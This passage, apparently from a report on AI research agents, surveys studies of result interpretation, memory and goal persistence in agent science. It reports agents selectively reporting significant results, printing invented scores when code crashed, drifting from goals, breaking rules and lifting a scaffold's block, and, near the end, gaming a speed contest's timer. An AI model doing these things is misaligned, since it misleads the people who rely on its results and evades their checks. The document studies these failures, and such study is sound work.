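Prediction was also a separate skill. In every task with missing physics, the Claude 5.5 models, Fable 5.2 and Astra all predicted a further measurement within their stated range, even though the Claude 5.5 models often had the plate's properties wrong. A system that forecasts experimental results well may therefore misunderstand what produced them.

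Most of these models lacked understanding. Nobody had given them a reason to prefer one conductivity to another, and their failures do not seem to come from a lack of caution either. When Weston and colleagues told the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges to allow for a faulty simulator, the results didn't change. Describing Astra's strategy to them improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but their ranges contained the truth hardly more often than before, because the ranges narrowed as the estimates improved. More reasoning helped Opus 5.5 greatly, yet Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task and its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time.

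### Twenty useless variants

A stake in the outcome can distort interpretation even when the statistics are correct. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless changes to a training script and counts a change as a success if chance would produce such a good result only 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A researcher who reports only the successful test will mislead readers even if every number is correct. ExperiGen corrects for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive just under 5%, but only if the researcher counts every test.

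Picking the best of many runs also exaggerates the size of an effect. The best of 20 useless variants will on average be 1.87 standard deviations better than the typical one. If the standard deviation is 0.005 bits per byte, that is an apparent improvement of about 0.009, more than the gap between the two warmup runs.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured this kind of selection in current agents. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each recorded twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. Luna's code was sound, since on fresh data with no effect it gave significant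 results only 4% to 6% of the time, about what the 5% threshold allows.

Agents can also choose the metric after seeing the results. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna data from a study of the minimum wage and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked it for the most statistically compelling finding. Luna could measure employment in several ways, for example with or without managers. It was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure when that measure produced the most significant result.

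In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, which they typically counted as more than 300. But they never used the corrected result as the headline, and each agent gave the corrected figure in the opening of at most a quarter of its reports on significant findings. Epoch AI's agents overstated their results in a similar way.

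### Where the stake comes from

The pressure can come from a person. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test in which a supervisor tells the agent to report the one significant result out of 12 and suppress the rest. The result has a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong 3.1% of the time. That is above the limit of 0.0042 (0.05 / 12) that applies after correcting for 12 tests.

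A scaffold can have the same effect. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two automated research systems choose which experiment to take forward. They gave each system five candidates and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 then chose that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the swap. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Test data are supposed to be a final check, so using them to pick a winner makes the winner look better than it is. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first.

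Giving an agent an opinion can also bias it, at least in older models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents they were for or against immigration, then asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the Sonnet 5.5 or Luna agents given either view reported a significant result that matched it. Since Luna found false effects in nearly every simulated trial, asking for a finding of any kind may now be more dangerous than assigning an opinion.

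Agents sometimes prefer negative results. In both projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. Some of the people involved thought the agents had settled on the negative results too early, so a negative conclusion can also go beyond the evidence.

### A disinterested reader

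A second system with no stake in the outcome could interpret the first system's results. This should help against motivated reporting, because the second system would have no reason to keep the best of 20 variants and ignore the others. The arrangement extends the Scientist AI's separation of generator and estimator to experimental results.

It can do so only if it sees all 20. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw in automated research, including selective reporting. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' analyses passed a separate AI review based on short summaries. Many of the analyses were reasonable on their own, and the summaries left out what else the agents had tried.

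The records also have to show where each number came from. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asks agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the results met the standard set by the scientists who proposed the topics, and only 21 of 135 passed an integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the agents' papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors.

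A reader with no stake in the results may also understand too little to interpret them correctly. Most models in the heat-conduction test had no evident stake in the outcome and still reported the wrong properties. Another reader with the same understanding would probably accept the models' fits.

A reader with no stake in the results still brings prior beliefs to them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents the same artificial medical records, in which an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was called alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, and the prompt favoured no conclusion. Agents could make the mistake of adjusting for medical visits and medication use that came after the exposure, which hid some of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred this analysis in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs, while GPT-5.6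 Sol never did.

Prior beliefs can properly affect a conclusion. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. With a ratio of 4, a reader who starts at 80% ends at 94%, and one who starts at 5% ends at 17%. But a belief about vaccines should not determine which adjustment is correct, as it seems to have done for Opus 4.8. LawZero's Predictor would have prior beliefs too. If a reader reports the likelihood ratio separately, other people can see how much of the conclusion came from the data.

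### When interpretation needs another experiment

An agent can begin interpreting results with read-only access to them, but it has to run code to resolve some doubts. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, an auditor that compares an agent's paper with its code and then executes the code to check the paper's claims. ReAgent therefore needs a sandbox, an affordance it wouldn't need if it only read the paper.

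Gunsilius and colleagues use a sandbox to correct for selective reporting. They reset the agent and rerun it on random parts of the data, some where its original analysis looks at least as favourable as before and some where it looks less so. The corrected p-value is

corrected p = λ × p

where λ is how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks that favourable, divided by how often it chooses it overall. In the minimum-wage example, λ was 1.72, so a p-value of 0.025 became 0.043. In the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's false findings from 98% to about 5%. It can also miss real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 50% of trials, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method is expensive as well, since the minimum-wage example took 3,000 reruns. But it would be hard to use on human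 researchers, who can't forget what they have already seen.

Rerunning an analysis cannot replace a missing measurement. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should try to disprove results instead of building stories around them, but points out that agents analysing biological data have no direct access to experiments. Kosmos had this problem with the mouse brains. The data captured a single moment, so no further analysis of them could show how quickly the cells were making nucleotides.

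A model can sometimes recover without running a new experiment. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 rarely ran the low-power experiments that Astra relied on, and recovered mainly by working out which of its data to trust. Every model in the heat-conduction test could run four more experiments. Astra always ran all four, Fable 5.2 nearly always did, and most of the others stopped early.

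## Memory across a long project

Six pairs of five-minute warmup runs take an hour, and a language model can read the whole record of them in one prompt. A project that lasts for weeks produces far more text than a model can read at once. A person or a program then has to decide what to keep, where to keep it and when to show it to the model again.

### Five forms of memory

| Form | What goes into it | When the model reads it | How it fails |
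|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Instructions, results and the model's own reasoning so far | At every step | It fills up, and answers can get worse well before that |
| Summary | A shorter version of the context, made when the context is nearly full | At every step afterwards | It leaves out a detail that later matters, or turns a guess into a fact |
| External store | Notes, papers or lessons that someone chose to save | When the agent searches for them | The agent never looks, or finds something out of date |
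| Experiment log | Every action and result, copied in by ordinary code | When the agent searches it | It grows too long to use without good search tools |
| Weights | Whatever further training teaches the model | At every step, with no search | New training can overwrite old knowledge, and nobody can look up where a belief came from |

In the warmup project, the error message from this morning's crash is in the context. By evening, a summary may have reduced it to "runs without warmup are unstable", leaving the learning rate at which the run crashed only in the log.

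*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes a summary that recorded a guess as fact. The paper's first agent condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that a game limited its moves, but it filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and never questioned it again.

Weights are the slowest form of memory to change, and they stay fixed in all the tests below. LawZero's design uses them as memory by adding new observations to the dataset for the next round of training.

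### The same model with more to remember

The clearest tests of memory use ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each button does by pressing it, and a rule that works on one level may fail on the next. The games resemble research in that the player has to work out unknown rules from their own experiments.

The score rewards players for needing few actions. According to Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, a completed level earns

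min((h / a)², 1.15)

where h is the number of actions a fairly typical person needs and a is the number the model used. A model that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 scores 0.25, so forgetting what a button does and trying it again is expensive.

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had old context summarised instead of deleted, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth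 as many tokens.

The square in the formula makes the improvement look larger than it is. On a level that the model solves either way, using 41% fewer actions is enough to raise the score that much. OpenAI also changed both settings at once and reported no separate score for each.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using games it does not publish. In one version, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software kept Astra's reasoning and summarised long conversations.

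| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning and summaries kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped Astra when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it had the fuller record. Much of the extra reasoning probably repeated what it had already worked out. Forecasters of experimental results likewise gained far more from past records than from extra reasoning. The bottom row also suggests that private reasoning was not the most important thing to keep, since the fuller record helped just as much when the model did little or no private reasoning.

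Fox and colleagues gave an agent a different form of memory, a complete log it could search with code. With GPT-5.5, the log raised the average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. It made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, but in a game about steering two blocks through a maze, the average rose from 34.2% to 100%.

They also tested NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. In the first game, agents with the log did only slightly better than agents without it. After five games in a row with the log carried over, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. Memory is most useful when the past contains information that the present situation doesn't show. This is common in research, where a training script, for example, doesn't show which changes to it have already failed.

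### Using the record

Saved information helps an agent only if the agent can find it again. When Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.5 open its log but not search it or run code, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the agent with a full set of tools but no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Some of the gain from Python may come from using it to simulate the game, but an agent needs affordances to get much out of a long log.

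*LabBook* (2026) separates notes from logs. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 30 attempts to improve a solution to each of nine problems. It kept rewriting a short notebook and could look up any earlier experiment in a log. The table shows final scores on two of the problems. One is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, and the other is to plan deliveries within set times.

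| Memory | Points | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and log | 0.945 | 0.994 |
| Log only | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 0.889 | 0.878 |
| Notebook only | about 0.63 | 0.667 |
| None | about 0.63 | 0.667 |

On these problems, the notebook helped only when the log was also available. It seems to have worked as a guide to the evidence rather than a replacement for it.

The row with the whole history is an important control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent does as well with the raw record of earlier work as with a condensed version, the test shows that past information helps but not that condensing it does. Here the raw record did worse than the notebook and log, and it cost more than twice as much over all the problems.

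Tests of memory are easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the memory system in its earlier comparisons saved records that were never read, so the versions that were supposed to have memory also ran without it.

### Notes that only grow

Wu and colleagues tracked an agent's files over seven runs of ARC-AGI-3. The agent often rewrote its scripts but only added to its notes. In one game, it first wrote that the player occupied two cells, then added a note that corrected this to one cell, and 80 actions later went back to two. The mistaken correction stayed in the file with nothing to mark it as wrong. The agent coped with such contradictions by checking the log.

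The worst errors came from the scripts, when an agent reused a fixed value from an earlier level where it no longer held. In the two-block maze, the control that brought the blocks together worked in reverse on the next level. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent reused the old direction. In two of the runs, it then rewrote its scripts so that the direction had to be set for each level. In the third, it changed the stored value, which was wrong again one level later.

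The warmup project could easily go wrong in the same way. A training script that fixes warmup at 50 steps gives the intended 5% in a run of 1,000 steps, but only 2.5% on a faster chip that completes 2,000. A script that sets warmup to 5% of the run's length is correct in both cases.

### Papers written by agents for agents

Memory can also pass from one research project to the next. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a private archive where AI agents could store papers and search for them by meaning. They had Agent Laboratory write 40 papers in a row on better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before writing each paper, the agents read five earlier ones from the archive and five from the ordinary literature.

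GPT-4o mini initially solved 70.2% of the problems, and the best method the agents found raised this to 78.2%. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, their best scores were 73.4% and 73.8%, with little progress after about ten papers. These scores are at least 4.4 percentage points lower, or at least 22 problems.

The agents used the same 500 problems to develop and judge their methods, which probably inflates the scores both with and without the archive. But the best method also raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. Three more runs of 40 papers averaged 77.4% on MATH-500, so the first run's result was not just luck.

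An archive can also preserve mistakes. When an experiment crashed, the agents' repair step sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder, or with code that printed realistic but invented scores. Schmidgall and Moor had people check the code and output behind every accuracy figure they reported. Without such checks, an invented score becomes evidence for the next paper.

### Learning a board game from notes

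Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game with 21 possible objectives. The model plays the same opening segment repeatedly, and once the software summarises its context, it can keep specific information only through its notes.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more explicit guide helped more. So the models could use good notes to some extent but did not write them, partly because they rarely tried different decks of cards and so had little new to write down.

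Newer models do learn. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of only two, which leave almost no time for learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. The comparison doesn't isolate memory completely, because the models could still take notes in the short runs. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, much as Wu and colleagues' agents did.

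Keeping more context can help one model and hurt another. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its context at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until about 880,000, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary.

### A memory organised around hypotheses

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research memory with three layers. The lowest holds the abstract and main claims of each paper, which the agent searches by meaning. The middle layer is a map of concepts and their relationships, built from many papers. The top layer is a table of the hypotheses under investigation, with the evidence for and against each one and a level of confidence. This table always stays in the agent's context.

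For warmup, the lowest layer would contain Kosson and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 training with and without warmup. The middle layer would link warmup to peak learning rate and the curvature of the loss surface. In the top layer, a run that failed at a high peak rate without warmup would support the theory that warmup lets a network tolerate larger rates. An item moves up from the lowest layer if the same pattern appears in enough papers, and it moves up to the table if it bears on an open hypothesis.

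After finding each new piece of evidence, the agent must record which hypotheses the evidence supports or contradicts, then direct its next search to the most uncertain hypothesis. This is meant to prevent a common failure, in which an agent summarises paper after paper without ever revising its conclusions.

The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a position paper that reports no tests. The closest evidence comes from ML-Master 2.0, a contest-solving system whose memory also has three layers. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that the system did best with all three layers, but the comparison used only one run of each version.

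The confidence column could also lead an agent to count evidence twice, if it reads "80% confident" and then updates on evidence that already went into that figure. It would be safer to store how strongly each result favours one hypothesis over another and recalculate the total each time.

### Findings and plans

A record of findings can go to a model that keeps no state of its own. The model treats the findings as evidence, and under Bayes' rule it doesn't matter whether the model was there when they came in. If the results are independent once we assume a particular theory,

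odds now = odds at the start × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

where each LR is a result's likelihood ratio. Take the invented numbers for the two theories of warmup, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the tolerance theory. A run that fails without warmup has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and a run that succeeds has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. After two failures and a success, in any order, the odds are

2 × 3 × 3 × 1/7 ≈ 2.6

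which is a probability of 72%. A fresh copy of LawZero's Predictor could work this out from the log, so the ban on carrying memory between queries doesn't stop it from using everything a project has found.

A plan such as "Next, double the peak rate and run six pairs" is an instruction that stays in force until someone cancels it. If a scaffold gives that line to a fresh model every morning, the project has a persistent goal even though the model does not.

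AgentRxiv suggests that findings can be enough to make progress. Each paper came from a new run with the same research direction in its prompt, so the agents inherited results but not unfinished plans. A model can often work out the next step again from the goal and the findings, although OpenAI's result suggests that doing so after every action is slow and leads to worse decisions.

In practice, most memories mix findings and plans. Astra's notes on the puzzle games contained rules and coordinates as well as unfinished plans. The log in PRO-LONG also records the agent's plan with every action. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's other files after every call, the score barely changed (40.7% against 41.2%), but the plans in the log remained. A better test of the distinction would delete the plans from the log and keep everything else.

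*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a version of Karpathy's loop in which a person maintains a file of known findings and constraints between runs. The file prohibited training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), but the agent tried it at least six times. Writing down a rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. The rule might also need to change. If the file includes the finding behind the rule, for example that 100 epochs made the model memorise last month's small dataset, a later reader can check whether that finding still applies.

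Findings can also carry a goal without stating one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes models that mostly kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task. When the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had strayed from its goal, the models often strayed too, continuing the record as if it were their own. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

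Deleting every plan would not solve the problem either, because plans are sometimes part of the evidence. Suppose the log shows five pairs of warmup runs and a difference that is just significant at the 5% level. If warmup does nothing, the chance of finding a significant difference is 5% when the researcher decided on five pairs in advance, but about 14% when the researcher planned to check after every pair and stop at the first significant difference. The runs may be identical in both cases, so a reader needs the plan to know which figure applies.

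So a laboratory notebook has to contain plans, and whether a model reads them as findings or as plans to follow depends on its training as well as on the text. For example, "On Tuesday the team decided to run five pairs" is a finding about the team. LawZero's source tags would mark it as something people said, and the Predictor should use it as evidence without adopting the plan. A model trained to follow instructions may treat the same sentence as an order.

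Memory is hardest to keep separate from goals when it is stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend regularly retraining agents on their accumulated experience. But a network trained on records of an agent pursuing a goal can learn to pursue that goal, as well as learning the facts in the records. A plan can't be found and removed from a trained network the way it can be crossed out of a notebook.

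## Holding a goal over a long project

The goal of the warmup project is to find out whether warmup helps small language models, while the plan for Tuesday may be to run five pairs. If those runs crash, the plan has to change but the goal shouldn't. In a project that lasts for days, something has to keep the work directed at the same goal through many changes of plan, but it doesn't have to be the model.

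### Where a goal can be stored

Training can build a goal into a model's weights, as when PaperScout was rewarded for finding new relevant papers. A person can write the goal into the prompt. A scaffold can hold it as a rule, such as restarting the agent if it stops with time left. A scoring program can turn it into a number for the agent to raise or lower. A person can also keep the goal in mind and step in when the work strays from it. Most systems combine several of these methods. Autoresearch has written instructions, a score that the agent cannot edit, and a person who chose both.

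A goal in the weights is hard to inspect or change, and a goal in the prompt competes with everything the model reads later. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that how strongly a model tended to rank its developer's instructions above other text was a poor predictor of whether it would drift from its goal.

Moving the goal into code should help, but the direct evidence is thin. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in which ordinary code stored the current plan for the model to consult. The agent never abandoned the plan when it had this store, but did so at every scored step when the store was removed. The comparison is weak because Arjmandi scored the agent without the store against a plan that the code had worked out but never showed it. Only two runs without the store were usable, both on one game, and no version of the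 agent completed a level in 52 runs.

### AlphaEvolve keeps the goal in code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, is a much more successful example. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a person defines what to achieve and the system works out how. The person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score.

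Ordinary code then repeats a cycle. It draws a program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes an edit. The code applies the edit, has the evaluator score the new program, and stores the program with its score. It is more likely to pick programs with better scores for later edits.

On one problem, AlphaEvolve's programs scored higher the fewer multiplications they needed to multiply two grids of numbers. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

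The project's persistent goal is in the evaluator and in the rule that favours high scores. Each prompt contains a program and an instruction to improve it, so the model doesn't need to be given the project's purpose or keep any memory between calls.

Novikov and colleagues also ran a version that kept the evaluator but always showed the model the original program. This tested the effect of removing memory, since the goal stayed in place and only the record of earlier attempts was missing. The version did clearly worse on both problems they tried, so a lasting goal evidently achieves much less without a lasting record.

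Users of AlphaEvolve have to provide the evaluator. The commercial version, described in Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, supplies the language models, the database and the code that builds the prompts. Writing a good evaluator can be quick or slow. In Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the researchers needed at most a few hours on average to set up each of 67 mathematical problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months revising what they had asked for, because seeing the results made them notice constraints they hadn't thought to state. The mathematical problems were probably quicker to set up because many came from the literature with a quantity to maximise already defined.

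A person's knowledge also matters after the evaluator is finished. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a q × q grid. Without hints, its sets left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately got much closer and eventually found such sets. The hint gave a more ambitious target but no method, and the evaluator had not changed.

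### Telling effort from ability

An agent that fails to reach its goal may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the second possibility separately. They tested a model's skills one at a time, worked out how well it would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with how well it actually did:

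goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Here "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means the model used all the ability it had, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm and an average of 16 readings by only

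0.8 / √16 = 0.2 cm

Suppose, with invented results, that there are four blocks of 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best tower is 19 cm. When the only task is to estimate heights, a model does it well enough that choosing blocks by those estimates would give an average of 18.8 cm. When the model builds towers, however, they average 17.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is

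(17.9 − 16) / (18.8 − 16) ≈ 0.68

A second model also builds towers averaging 17.9 cm, but it scores 1 because it measures so poorly that this is the most its skill allows. The first model could have built taller towers by using more of its skill.

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1 for goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Long prompts did not explain the drop. The models ranked in a similar order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

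The method assumes that a small task needs less persistence than a large one, and that the model knows how the small tasks fit together. It also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt, so a model that seems lazy may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. The models are old, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models because these often made up their measurements.

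An object that is usually useful can apparently distract a model from its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

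Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about a move, they could recover a rough map and the next several steps of a plan, but afterward the activity was more about the next move. If this holds for larger models, a long-range plan may be easy to lose even within a single step, which is another reason to write it down.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) measured the opposite problem, agents that pursue a task on a computer even when it is unsafe or impossible. It scored whether a model intended to pursue the task separately from whether it succeeded. On average, the models showed this intention in 80.8% of cases. Llama 3.2 11B showed it in 88.8% but completed only 17.7% of the tasks, so it seemed safe mainly because it was incompetent. These results are consistent with those of Everitt and colleagues, because a model can do sloppy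 work towards a goal and still fail to ask whether it should pursue that goal.

### Two research questions and six days

Block towers have a known best answer, unlike most research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The submissions' authors graded the results.

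One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound only when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, its own computer and open access to the web. It could start helper agents, keep a log and check its remaining time and money. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

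The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPUs that kept crashing, all without help. The researchers had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected an endless loop of errors instead. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

The authors rejected both papers. The one on personality traits scored 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN scored 1. Both agents spent less than half their model credits.

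These results are early evidence, since they come from only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5. But the logs show where the projects went wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure.

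### Which component was missing

The agents drew large conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The AI reviewer had raised the same objection, so the system as a whole could spot the flaw, even though the agent's misjudgement of its evidence looks like a lack of intelligence. The agent treated the objection as one complaint among many and gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewer.

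**Creativity.** Both agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. When those hypotheses failed, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never found a better test or a new way to frame the question. The obvious candidates for what they lacked are again intelligence and a source of variety. The collaborators disagree about the cause, and some think the agents committed to a conclusion too early. One way to find out would be to give a fresh copy of the model the question and the results so far. If the copy had better ideas, the problem would be the accumulated context rather than the model's ability.

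The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never went back to look for a seventh, though it had more than 100 hours left. It most likely lacked a persistent goal, since it kept trying to produce a paper but gave up on building an alarm. It didn't lack affordances, because it could have started a helper with a clean context at any time. The set-up encouraged the change of goal by requiring a paper and offering no way to report failure. It is also hard to say when a change of goal is a mistake. If no alarm of this kind were possible, showing that would be a fine result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators in general have no accepted way to distinguish drift from reasonable adaptation.

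The agent studying personality traits set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Another agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Both could see how much time and money they had left and checked often, so they lacked neither information nor affordances. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents did not understand how much an AI can do in an hour because they had learned about deadlines from human writing. That would be a gap in intelligence. But the behaviour also resembles Gemini 1.5 Pro's with the blocks, which Everitt and colleagues would count as low goal-directedness. Telling the two apart would require a separate test of how well the agents estimate what they can do in an hour.

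**Following instructions.** The agents acknowledged the rules early on but later broke them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that each had received. Kirgis and colleagues blame memory, because instructions can get lost when the scaffold condenses a long context. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, since both agents broke the rules even though a bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the other only five times. This is the easiest failure to fix from outside, since a few lines of code can count pages and reject a paper that is too long. The code should not leave the decision to a model, however. The scaffold was supposed to block writing for the first 48 hours, but a helper agent could lift the block if it judged that there had been enough exploration.

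Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped early, the scaffold had a second copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work. The first agent had left money unspent, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. The scaffold's rule kept the agent working but didn't supply the judgement it lacked. Its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

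### When the score replaces the question

An agent can also stick to a goal too literally. In 2026, researchers tested this kind of persistence with a speed contest on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. The models had to train a neural network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

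Fable 5 set a new record of 1.83 seconds. Its main idea was to train on shrunken images first, which are faster to process, and switch to full-size ones later. People had used this method for other image collections, but not in the public history of this contest. The other two models could not beat the record. When they started from an older, slower program, they mostly shortened the training schedule.

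All three models also found ways to lower the measured time without training any faster, and Fable 5 did so most often. It moved data preparation to before the timer started, which would have brought its best time down to 1.77 seconds. It submitted near-identical copies of a program so that one might run on a faster machine. It also added a 60-second pause before the timer started to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

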